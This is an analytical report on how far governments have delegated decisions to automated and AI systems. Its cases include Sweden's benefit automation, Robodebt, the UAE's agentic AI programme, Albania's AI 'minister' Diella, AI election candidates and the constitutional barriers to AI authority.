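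A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a more direct test. Staff on a child-protection hotline there see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call, and for a time the fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the staff's choices with the scores the system should have shown. They found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

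Unlike many reviewers, these workers had heard the allegation from the caller and could read the family's records for themselves, so they had information that conflicted with the wrong score. A Dutch official with an unexplained flag on a childcare claim had much less to compare it with.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, which limits how many errors they could have caught. If the software had been wrong in 5% of cases, clerks would have corrected fewer than a fifth of its mistakes, even if every change they made was right. The low rate doesn't prove that they approved bad results.

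Counting human-approved decisions as automated would change the automated share less in Sweden than in Germany. Caseworkers decided 16 million cases within Sweden's automated processes. Even if they had merely approved the system's answer every time, counting those cases as automated would raise the share only from 82% to 93%. In Germany, where full automation is rare but advisory software is common, the same assumption could raise the share from a small minority to a large minority.

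Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows full automation only where officials have no discretion, and rule-based software already suits that work. AI is more useful where the law calls for judgment, such as in reading medical evidence, but there the law still requires an official. AI could therefore come to determine most decisions while officials still sign them, and official totals of automated decisions would not include these cases. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that German officials may stop using their legal discretion and simply accept an algorithm's recommendation.

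### Routine cases and policy

Automated decisions of this kind are evidence that governments will let machines apply rules, but only weak evidence that they will let machines choose the rules. Sweden can process a tax return without an official because parliament has already set the rates and deductions, which the next parliament can change by ordinary statute.

Most decisions of this kind also carry little weight, because a fixed formula leaves no room for judgment. Nav's officials still assess almost every application for the single-parent benefit, because several of the conditions require discretion. Disability benefit depends on a series of judgments about health, work and income. It cost 133 billion kroner in 2025, more than four times as much as child benefit, for which software made 64% of the decisions.

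Applying a rule and making one are harder to separate in practice. Whoever translates legislation into code can change the law's effect, and the Swedish agencies told auditors that this translation is critical to getting correct decisions. In Robodebt, officials chose an averaging step that worked like a new rule on income, and the software applied it to hundreds of thousands of people although parliament had never passed such a rule. If an AI system wrote such code and nobody checked it, the AI would influence policy even though rule-based software still made each decision.

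Automating discretion would be a much stronger precedent, and Australia may be close to trying it. A 2026 bill on the country's disability insurance scheme would let computers exercise discretion and make evaluative judgments, which is believed to be a first (Barlow, *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*). The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) warns departments that Senate committees will ask whether such a system would apply fixed criteria to decisions that should depend on the merits of each case. A machine-learning system might avoid that objection because it can weigh many facts at once, but it would then be making the judgments that governments have so far reserved for people.

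## Government programmes to run the state by machine

Sweden's parental benefit system and Australia's Robodebt each automated one kind of decision, but a few governments have planned systems to run a whole economy or administration. Chile and the Soviet Union tried this with the computers of the 1960s and 1970s. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is now trying it with AI agents and has promised to move half of its federal government's work to them by April 2028.

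### Early attempts in Chile and the Soviet Union

Chile's socialist government began Project Cybersyn in 1971 to manage the companies it had nationalised. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, designed it with Chilean engineers. Factories sent figures on output, raw materials and absenteeism to Santiago by telex, a network of teleprinters. A program compared each new figure with the factory's recent record and picked out changes too large to be chance. It alerted the factory's manager first, and higher officials only if the problem persisted.

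Cybersyn thus reported problems for people to solve. It was most useful in October 1972, when lorry owners went on strike and officials used its telex machines to direct the lorries still running. The engineers also built a control room, but the government never ran the economy from it. The project ended when the army overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973.

The Soviet plan was more ambitious. In the early 1960s, the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, a computer network that would give planners current figures for the whole economy. It would connect a centre in Moscow to about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones. The technology was difficult, but the ministries were a bigger obstacle. Factories and ministries often distorted their figures to get easier targets, and the network would have exposed the distortions. The finance ministry and the Central Statistical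 Administration also fought over who would control it. The finance minister opposed the full plan at a Politburo meeting in October 1970, and the Politburo approved only a reduced version. Ministries then built their own systems, many of which couldn't exchange data.

Ministries in the UAE are less able to resist the AI programme, because the rulers who ordered it also judge the ministers who carry it out.

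### The UAE's plan

The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. On 23 April 2026, its prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The stated purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers and agency heads partly on how quickly they adopt the technology.

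In May, the cabinet approved the first services for conversion, in four groups: those for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It also launched training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, as Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, runs the programme and divided it into five tracks: training, technology and data, internal operations, strategy, and public services (*Al Gergawi* (2026), from the state news agency WAM).

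The government launched its first four agents the same month, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Most of them assist staff, judging by Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. The procurement agent supports purchasing teams, and the customer service agent finds information for employees serving customers. Albania's plan goes further, as it would hand public procurement to Diella.

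In June, the UAE government gave 50 federal bodies 90 days to redesign a service or process around AI agents. *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) says they had to launch it within that time, while *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* (Middle East AI News) says they only had to begin implementing it.

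The strategy track started in August and extended the programme beyond routine services. It covers seven areas, including policy, foresight and government performance. Its principle is "human leads, AI enables" (Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026)).

On 25 November, the UAE cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. It also reviewed the rollout of Mira, an AI assistant that will help people use government services from March 2027, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

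### Half of what

The government has described its target in several ways. The 12 May description is from Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), and the others are from the announcements above.

| Date in 2026 | Half of what | What it should become |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Sectors, services and operations | Agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" |
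| 12 May | Processes and services | AI models that can carry out tasks and make decisions independently |
| 18 May | Federal services and operations | Agentic AI systems and operating models |
| 20 May | Internal operations and, as a separate target, public services | Agentic AI systems or models |
| 25 November | Operations, services and procedures | Models "supported by Agentic AI" |

The November version requires much less than the April one, because an agent that summarises a file for an official supports the process even if the official makes every decision. The change may just reflect loose wording in press releases, but WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) used the weaker phrase again two days later.

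None of these versions sets a target for the share of decisions that AI makes. Their targets are for services and operations, which vary greatly in size. If ten of a government's 100 services handle 90% of its cases, converting those ten would affect far more cases than converting the 50 least-used services.

A count of services can mislead, as Dubai's electricity and water authority, DEWA, shows. It says 16 of its 21 services, or 76%, are now "autonomous" and enhanced by AI. But 13 of the 16 are supported by its payment reconciliation framework, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). Those 13 make up 62% of DEWA's services. If AI's only role in them is to match payments to accounts, DEWA could pass a 50% target without AI making any decisions about customers.

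Mira could have the same effect across the federal government. Officials say all government services will be on it before the end of 2027 (Khaleej Times, *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027*, 2026). If a service counts as converted once people can reach it through an AI agent, the government would meet its target for services months early. However, Mira mostly does the applicant's work. It finds the right service, fills in information the government already has and submits the application. The responsible government body may still have to act on some procedures (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you*, 2026).

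The target also leaves out much of the state because it covers only the federal government, which handles matters such as passports and federal taxes. Each emirate has its own government for matters such as land and most business licences, and those governments' decisions would have to be counted separately even if all federal work were automated.

### Who measures progress

The ministries and agencies that have to meet the target also decide how to measure it. In each one, a team headed by the minister or chief sets targets and chooses the indicators. The government assesses these ministers on adoption, so they have an incentive to choose indicators that make adoption look high.

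The programme's leaders also head bodies that have made pledges under it. In June, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each pledged to convert 75% of their work. Al Gergawi heads the ministry and chairs the committee that runs the programme. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed chairs the Presidential Court and oversees the whole programme. He also led a ministerial council's review of the government's AI initiatives on 9 November, but WAM's report on it, *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence & Development reviews national programmes* (2026), gives no progress figures.

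Some of the other targets can't be tested as they stand. One target in the November strategy is to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. If more than 53% of outputs are already accurate, a 90% rise would take accuracy above 100%. The target may instead be 90% fewer errors, so that a service with five mistakes in every 100 cases would have to cut them to one in 200. Checking that would require the error rate from before the programme began, which isn't in the announcement.

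### Which decisions stay with people

Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said on 14 October that the government had mapped all its services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. He said the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. To reach half of all services, the government would therefore have to convert about 71% of those it considers suitable.

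Al Olama also said that no AI agent may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood, "especially at this point", because nobody yet knows what the technology can do (Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026)). He gave passport renewal as an example of a suitable low-risk task. The rule could change well before 2050 because it rests on present uncertainty, and a minister's remark on a panel is less binding than a statute.

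The rule's scope is also unclear. Mira's first services include residency permits, which most of the UAE's foreign workers need to keep their jobs. The emirate of Ajman has used an AI agent to renew a trade licence, without which a shop can't legally open. Refusing either one would affect someone's livelihood. The rule would make more sense if agents could only approve applications and people handled every refusal, as with parental benefit in Sweden, but Al Olama didn't say that it works this way.

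In the April announcement, Sheikh Mohammed used the phrase "without human intervention" to describe what AI models can already do. *Beware of Government by AI*, by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, treats it as a description of the plan and calls the plan reckless. That reading is understandable, because the same announcement promised autonomous decision-making. The phrase conflicts less than it seems to with "human leads, AI enables", which is the principle of the strategy track and so concerns policy. The government could let agents complete passport renewals alone while officials kept control of policy. Al Gergawi's comparison of an agent to an extra team member who carries out assigned tasks fits both phrases.

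In April, before Al Olama described the limits, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argued that one faulty agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, and that a long chain of automated steps hides the cause. In one of their examples, a migrant worker loses legal residency because a system can't read the employer's paperwork. The livelihood rule would prevent that if it covers residency permits and officials enforce it.

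To catch errors, the government has built what Al Olama calls a control tower. Every federal AI agent must connect to it, and it logs the agents' actions and reasoning so that people and other AI systems can audit them continuously. This could reveal faults much sooner than the lawsuits that exposed Robodebt. But under the UK regulator's test, auditing a decision later doesn't make it a human one.

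A UAE design guide from August requires AI agents to get the customer's approval before they act, pass exceptional cases to an employee, and let the customer object or make corrections, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026). These protections are useful, but the customer's approval doesn't make the decision a human one, because the customer is approving a request to the state and an agent could still decide the outcome.

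It is also unclear who is responsible for mistakes. At the October panel, a speaker said that institutions that deploy an agent are responsible for any harm it causes. Gulf News attributes the remark to Al Olama, but WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) attributes it to Gabon's digital minister. In Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, risk consultant Aben Pagar says that governance rules in the Gulf are often stronger on paper than in daily operations.

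Pressure for speed could weaken human control even where the rules require it. The strategy track aims to make complex decisions ten times as fast, and the training track aims to give 80,000 employees the productive capacity of 800,000. If an official now spends 30 minutes on a file, a tenfold increase in output would leave three. That might be enough time to judge the result if the agent does the clerical work, but not to check the agent's facts as well.

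### What the government has reported so far

The available results come from government bodies, and no auditor appears to have published a figure for the programme. According to Al Olama, half of federal employees had completed their AI training by October, and the rest were due to finish by August 2027. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs said in May that it was running about 140 AI assistants, but neither this figure nor the training figure measures how many decisions AI makes.

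WAM's October survey of AI in public services includes several completed transactions, but the emirates carried them out, and the 50% target applies to the federal government. For federal bodies, the survey mentions training, specialised assistants and a new laboratory that will test services before launch. It doesn't say how many services were completed in the 90-day programme, although the 90 days had ended. Some federal services may well be working, but nobody outside the government can tell how many.

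### Abu Dhabi and other programmes

Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, could count separately from the UAE. It has its own executive, and the federal constitution protects its powers, so it fits the definition of an autonomous region. It aims to become the first government built around AI by 2027. It has promised to automate every government process and introduce more than 200 AI systems under its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, which has a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion).

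Its public services platform, TAMM, has 3.8 million users, and WAM reports that it processes 95% of requests using AI. This includes requests where the AI only reads a document or directs the request to the right office, so the figure does not show that AI makes most of the decisions. TAMM has completed just over 1.9 million cases through conversational AI, or about one for every two users. Another feature, AutoGov, renews some licences and medical appointments before they expire. These renewals may follow a fixed rule based on the expiry date, which would make them automated decisions but not AI ones.

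In September, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, also used an AI platform for the first time to analyse proposals and write summaries before a meeting. Its members still make the decisions, but Niu's work on imperial China suggests that whoever prepares the summaries can gain influence over them. Consultants from Deloitte, which has built AI tools for Abu Dhabi, expect officials to keep setting policy (Al Hammadi, *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*).

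Dubai started its own programme in October to assess hundreds of possible uses of AI agents across 33 government bodies (The National, *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services*, 2026).

In August 2025, China's State Council also set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in a plan that covers public administration as well as industry. Penetration measures how widely people and organisations use a technology, so China could meet both targets while officials made every decision.

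### AI in law-making

The UAE's use of AI in legislation may matter more than its automated services, because one law can bind the whole population. In April 2025, the cabinet approved a system to connect federal and local laws with court judgments, government procedures and public services. It would track the laws' effects and suggest amendments.

The government expects it to speed up law-making by up to 70%, a figure repeated in Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services*. This is an aim rather than a measured result, and it is ambiguous. If a law now takes ten months, cutting the time by 70% would reduce it to three months, while working 70% faster would reduce it to about six.

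People still have to adopt the laws that AI drafts. The cabinet sends bills to the Federal National Council, which has only an advisory role, and the president and the council of the seven rulers then give them legal force. AI-drafted laws would count as AI decisions by weight only if ministers and rulers approved them without reading them. Cutting a ten-month process to three months leaves less time for reading, but a larger share of that time could go to debate if AI takes over the legal research.

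### The plan on each reading

By count, the UAE could get close to a yes, but meeting its target would not be enough by itself. Let *v* be the share of all decisions that belong to converted services, *h* the share of those that no official meaningfully considers, and *l* the share of these in which a system trained on data determines the outcome. The AI share of all decisions is

*v* × *h* × *l*

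The values below are invented to show what a majority would require.

| Converted services | *v* | *h* | *l* | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of decisions, all made by AI | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Half of decisions, with some human review and fixed rules | 50% | 80% | 70% | 28% |
| The busiest services, with the same review and rules | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50.4% |

AI has a majority only in the last case, and only if the federal government makes all of the state's decisions. If the federal government makes 60% of them and AI makes none of the emirates' decisions, the AI share falls to 30%. The value of *l* could be low, because an agent may interpret a request and collect the documents while a conventional program applies the eligibility rules.

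If decisions are weighted by importance rather than counted, the plan as described would fall well short of government mainly by AI. The livelihood rule reserves many of the most serious individual decisions for people. These include housing support, if it counts as a matter of livelihood. The federal housing programme has made more than 75,000 support decisions since 1999, worth over 54 billion dirhams. That is fewer than 3,000 a year, too few to affect a count much, but each was worth about 720,000 dirhams ($196,000) on average. The plan also doesn't propose to let AI order detention, and people still adopt the laws. AI's share of decisions measured by money could rise if the tax and procurement agents began to settle assessments and award contracts alone.

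If governing means having final authority, the state would not be governed mainly by AI under the federal plan. The plan doesn't give AI the final decision on laws, the budget or senior appointments, and the rulers have strong reasons to keep that power. They could also cancel the whole programme.

### What a report in 2028 would have to show

The two-year deadline falls in April 2028. A report that half of services use AI agents would show that the government had met some version of its target, but it would reveal little about who governs. To support a yes based on the number of decisions, the report would need to list every federal and emirate service and how many decisions each made in a year. It would also have to separate decisions that an official considered from those that an agent completed, and decisions that a trained model determined from those that followed a fixed rule. It should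 list approvals and refusals separately, since agents may handle only approvals.

An outside body would have to check these figures. The UAE Accountability Authority, the federal audit institution, could draw cases at random and trace each through the control tower's logs. If AI had decided 55% of a sample of 1,000 cases, the true share would probably lie between 52% and 58%. The auditors would also need to see how long officials spent on the cases they approved.

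To support a yes by weight, the report would also need figures for money, detention and the number of people bound, and a record of how much of each AI-drafted law officials had changed or debated. Even strong figures in April 2028 might come too early, because the arrangement has to last 365 days. If the government reached the required level only at its deadline, the first full year would end in April 2029.

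## AI systems given public office or put up for election

The United Arab Emirates plans to give AI agents official work without official titles. Albania gave an AI system called Diella the rank of minister in September 2025, but more than a year later there is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a contract or made any other ministerial decision. Elsewhere, campaigners have tried to get AI systems elected, and a company has announced a government of chatbots for a private island. People kept the legal power in each case.

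### From chatbot to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a text chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian state's portal for online services. The National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, built it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's language models. Diella directed people to the right service, and the portal's existing software then produced the document they needed. A later version added a voice and an animated figure in traditional dress, with the face of the actor Anila Bisha.

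On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. It would manage and award all public contracts, with no human involvement in the bidding, according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025). Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* quotes Rama promising "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission regularly criticises corruption in the country's public contracts, so Rama had a diplomatic reason to make this promise.

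The decree behind the appointment gave Diella no power of its own. President Bajram Begaj provided for Diella in the same decree that made Rama prime minister, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). The decree gave Rama authority "for the creation and functioning" of the system. Begaj did not call it a ministerial post, as Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* reports.

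On 18 September, the Albanian government played a recorded speech by Diella in parliament, the opposition protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate. The 82 Socialist members who voted approved the cabinet as a whole, without a separate vote on Diella.

*Should an AI Minister Fight Corruption?* (Ceva, 2026) notes that the government's website presents Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. But the news agency EFE reported in ABC Color in September 2026 that Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own, and that the government never named anyone who would be legally responsible for its decisions.

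### What Diella has decided so far

Diella seemed likely to have more influence than earlier political avatars. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* argued that it would probably decide, at least in part, which bids won public contracts. A year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, according to EFE. Reida Kashta, who heads Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished.

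Rama had described faster progress a few months earlier. He said Albanian experts had written 450 pages of specifications, the World Bank had approved them, and the government was ready to start building, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. In March he had set 2027 as the deadline for completing the reform, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). But work on the new system was only beginning in November, judging by Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. That leaves about 13 months to build, test and introduce it.

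Diella's actual work is still helping people use e-Albania. The government showed a video message from Diella when it launched a new model for centralised procurement on 17 November (Kalemi, 2026). According to the message, as reported in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella had handled more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and helped with more than 160,000 official documents, or roughly one document for every 19 interactions. The latest version, then 17 days old, was handling about 20,000 interactions a day. It can open the right service and help with the steps to prepare a document, much the same work as the UAE's assistant Mira does. Producing a certificate from an existing register requires no judgment, so these figures are not evidence that Diella makes decisions.

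The message described procurement as a task Diella had yet to carry out. Rama's account of it has also become more modest. In November he said that AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella would keep a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer had to collect paperwork for every bid. He also announced a second system, Gjoni, to focus on certain procurement processes. He added that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process "will not be closed off on Diella's screen", and that losing bidders will be able to check every page by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

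This retreats from the promise to take people out of the process, but it doesn't settle who will choose the winners. The award might automatically follow Gjoni's ranking of the bids, or an official might study the ranking before deciding. Rama's list of tasks is closer to the second arrangement.

Rama says that ministers no longer have any role in tenders, because a central purchasing body and other agencies now run them. By his account, a human minister in Diella's post would not award contracts either, so Diella's title matters little.

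### How much power a procurement system would have

Even a system that scored every bid might not choose the winners in any important sense. Suppose one firm offers to do a job for €1 million and gets 70 out of 100 for quality, while another asks for €1.2 million and gets 95. The price score is the lowest bid divided by the firm's own bid, times 100, so the firms get 100 and 83.3. If price has a weight of *w* and quality has the rest, their totals are

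100*w* + 70(1 − *w*) and 83.3*w* + 95(1 − *w*)

The cheaper firm wins if *w*, the weight given to price, is above 60%, and the better one wins if it is below. An official who sets the weight after learning which firms will bid can therefore pick the winner, even if an AI system does all the scoring. The same official could write a specification that only one firm can meet. An AI system would have more power if it judged the quality of the bids, and more still if it wrote the specifications.

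An AI that decided all public contracts would still control well under half of the money a government raises and spends. If contracts made up 30% of government spending, roughly the average in rich countries, and the government raised as much as it spent, the AI would control 15% of that total. For a majority by weight, it would also have to decide taxes, pensions or salaries, or have a majority on the two other measures, detention and the number of people bound.

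### The people responsible for Diella

Prosecutors accuse managers of AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, of taking bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group. A special court ordered house arrest for senior officials in December 2025 (Shehu 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). They included the director and her deputy, whom prosecutors had not formally charged by January 2026 (Koha, *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin*). EFE's report in September described the director as charged.

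24 Ore's *OCCRP* summarises further allegations from an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. In August 2025, men using a car with a police siren seized Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur. Meçe said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless his company withdrew complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect that the group that profited from the tenders also organised the kidnapping. When the investigation appeared in August 2026, the authorities had seized assets worth more than €40 million, but no court had convicted any of the accused.

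Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and EFE reported no sign that anyone had used Diella for irregularities. The case still weakens the argument that an AI system removes corruption because it can't take a bribe, since the people who run it can be bribed and they control its data, its instructions and the version in use. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government, makes a similar point in the OCCRP investigation. Automated scoring could, however, make corruption easier to detect if auditors outside the agency held copies of the bids, the criteria and the system's logs.

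The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who is responsible for decisions Diella might make. The case appeared to be pending in September 2026. The answer will matter only if Diella starts making decisions, in which case it could determine whether the government has to put a human official in charge of each one.

Bisha's lawsuit raises the same problem of responsibility. She says she signed a contract in December 2024 letting the government use her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year, and that nobody told her the figure would become a minister. She is seeking €1 million in damages from the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama, because suing Diella would achieve nothing. The government says the claim has no basis. An administrative court scheduled a hearing for 23 February 2026 on her request to suspend the use of her image.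 EFE dates her lawsuit to April, possibly because she filed the main claim after that request. The government was still releasing video messages from Diella in November.

Rama has also announced 83 AI assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament, and called them Diella's children. They would record debates, brief members on what they had missed and suggest whom to answer. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the date they are expected. The assistants could influence legislation more than Diella's cabinet seat, particularly if members stopped following debates themselves, but members would keep their votes.

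### AI candidates and their human stand-ins

Most AI "candidates" never reached a ballot. When one did, a person was the legal candidate and would have held the office.

| AI system or campaign | Election or party | Result | Who would have held, or holds, the legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alisa, a chatbot | Russian presidency, 2018 | Not on the ballot | Nobody |
| Michihito Matsuda's AI campaign | Mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | 4,013 votes (9%), last of three | Matsuda |
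| SAM, a chatbot | New Zealand parliament, planned for 2020 | Did not stand | Nobody |
| Leader Lars, a chatbot | Danish parliament, 2022 | Party not on the ballot | The party's human candidates |
| AI Steve | Brighton Pavilion, UK parliament, 2024 | 179 votes (0.3%), last | Steve Endacott |
| VIC, a chatbot | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | 327 votes (3%), out in the primary | Victor Miller |
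| AI party leader | Path to Rebirth, Japan, 2025 | No public office | Koki Okumura |

Matsuda campaigned with a picture of a robot and promised that AI would evaluate residents' requests. The three campaigns that reached a ballot won a total of 4,519 votes, less than half of the 10,000 that Manifold's market on an elected AI requires in addition to a win.

Miller promised the most complete transfer of power. He said VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) would make all the decisions while he carried out the tasks that needed a human. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that an AI system could not be a candidate, and the county listed Miller under his own name. Even if he had won and signed whatever VIC produced, he would have kept final authority because he could have broken his promise at any time.

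OpenAI also had power over VIC. It cut off Miller's access during the campaign, saying he was breaking its rules on political use. A mayor who left decisions to a company's model could lose it overnight if the company closed the account. Albania faces a similar risk because Diella runs on OpenAI's models through Microsoft, although a government would have more bargaining power and could switch suppliers.

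Endacott, a businessman, said he would vote in parliament according to policies that residents had developed with AI Steve and then scored. That would have made him more the residents' delegate than the AI's. He also chaired the company that built AI Steve, so his campaign advertised the company's product even though he lost.

Denmark's Synthetic Party was both a political party and an art project. The artists' collective Computer Lars created the party's chatbot leader, which discussed policy with users online. A few weeks before the 2022 election, the party had 11 of the more than 20,000 signatures it needed to take part.

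Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party, won no seats in the summer 2025 elections, and its founder resigned. Okumura, a doctoral student, won the contest to succeed him and said that an AI would lead the party and he would assist it. The AI's first job was to help decide how to distribute the party's resources, and it would not dictate members' political activities. A party can give an AI this role without changing any law, but the AI can govern only if the party wins power.

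Human politicians who use AI as a tool have done better than campaigns that presented software as the candidate. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer whose party, Team Mirai, uses AI to gather and sort voters' suggestions, won a seat in Japan's upper house in July 2025.

These results contrast with a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, in which about a quarter of European respondents favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. The results give no sign that many voters want an AI to vote for. But three contests can't show how people would vote if a serious party nominated an AI system, and voters may have rejected these candidates because they were obscure.

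### An island with a chatbot president

In 2025 Sensay, a private company that makes AI replicas of people, claimed to have formed an AI government for an island off Palawan in the Philippines. Chatbots modelled on historical figures would govern the island, with Marcus Aurelius as president and Winston Churchill as prime minister. The company invited people to register as online residents and propose policies for the chatbots to debate.

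The island remained under Philippine sovereignty after the announcement, so Philippine laws, courts and taxes still applied. The chatbots could at most decide what a private owner or tenant may decide, such as who can visit and what to build. Sensay had the final say even on these matters, because it could rewrite or ignore the chatbots. The island is neither a state nor an autonomous region, so it would fail the model resolution criteria even if the company followed the chatbots' every decision.

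### How a title could settle a forecast

Diella and Sensay Island could both produce a "yes" on a carelessly worded question, as these examples show.

| Possible question | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Will any country appoint an AI as a minister? | Yes, with Diella in September 2025 |
| Will a parliament approve a cabinet that includes an AI? | Yes, in Albania on 18 September 2025 |
| Will an AI government run any territory? | Open to dispute, if the judge accepts Sensay's description |
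| Will an AI award a public contract in Albania without an official considering the bids? | Not on current evidence |

The first question could also resolve "no" if the judge noticed that the Albanian president had avoided calling the role a ministerial post. The resolution would then depend largely on whether the judge relied on the government's website or the decree.

Leaders give up little by granting such titles and can gain attention abroad. In February 2026, Diella won an award for government innovation at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, although as far as the public record shows, it had not yet awarded any contracts. Leaders can also blame an AI minister when things go wrong, and Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* reports the worry that political avatars could become scapegoats for unpopular decisions.

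Announcements of this kind are a poor guide to what happens next. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* compares Diella with Rama's earlier announcements. TikTok was still easy to access after he announced a ban, and a plan for a small sovereign state for the Bektashi, a Muslim order, had made little public progress in a year. These are only two examples, both unfavourable, but they suggest that Rama's promises about procurement should get less weight than evidence of a working system.

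More AI ministers are likely. Albania's Diella is the only one among 197 states from 2023 to 2026, a rate of one in 788 state-years. At that rate, about six more would be appointed from 2027 to 2049. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single case, and other leaders could copy Albania or be put off by its experience. If one of those appointments were as honorary president or prime minister, a question about an "AI head of government" could resolve "yes" while human officials went on governing as before.

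Diella's title could still lead to real power. It gives the government a reason to build the procurement system it promised, and officials might later find it convenient to accept the system's rankings without reading the bids. Tender files would show this sooner than any change in Diella's rank, if they recorded who wrote the specification, who set the scoring weights and whether an official examined the ranking before the award took effect.

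## Legal barriers and the interests of those in power

Diella has a minister's rank, but the decree behind it left the legal authority with Albania's prime minister. For an AI system to make the final decisions on a state's laws, budget and senior appointments, the people who hold those powers would have to give them up, which in most democracies would require amending the constitution. The barriers to letting AI decide individual cases are much lower. A parliament could remove many by ordinary statute, and a minister could remove some by order.

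### Offices reserved for people

Few constitutions mention AI, but many describe office-holders in ways that fit only human beings. Members of the US Congress must be citizens and at least 25 years old, or 30 for the Senate. Changing these requirements takes a two-thirds vote in both houses and ratification by 38 of the 50 states. Congress last proposed a successful amendment in 1971. The Constitution sets no age or citizenship requirement for federal judges, so a dispute over an AI judge would depend on whether a machine can be a "judge".

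Germany has a stronger barrier. Under Article 20 of its Basic Law, all state authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections and through legislative, executive and judicial bodies. Article 79 forbids any amendment that affects this principle. An AI that voters couldn't remove and parliament couldn't overrule would almost certainly violate it, so Germany would need a new constitution before adopting one.

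The British Parliament could admit an AI by simple majority, because it can change almost any law, including the rules on who may sit in it. But it can't bind its successors, so a later Parliament could expel the AI in the same way. Under the model resolution criteria, the answer is no if a legislature can take authority back by ordinary statute.

States where a ruler could easily give an AI final authority are often those where the change would be hard to make permanent. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, is an example. Its Basic Law reserves the throne for descendants of the kingdom's founder, but a king issued that law by decree in 1992 and another king could amend it by decree. A king who gave an AI final authority could later withdraw it.

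### Delegating the power to make laws

A parliament could also remain in place and let an AI write the rules. The US Congress may delegate rule-making to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for breaking this limit only in 1935, and it reaffirmed the lenient test in 2025 in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*.

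That case is a useful precedent for AI. A private company prepares the financial projections behind a charge on telephone carriers, and both the projections and the charge count as approved unless the commission acts within 14 days. The court accepted the arrangement because the commission remained in control. An agency could presumably treat an AI system's figures in the same way. If no official examined them, the AI would in effect make the decision, although the agency would keep final authority.

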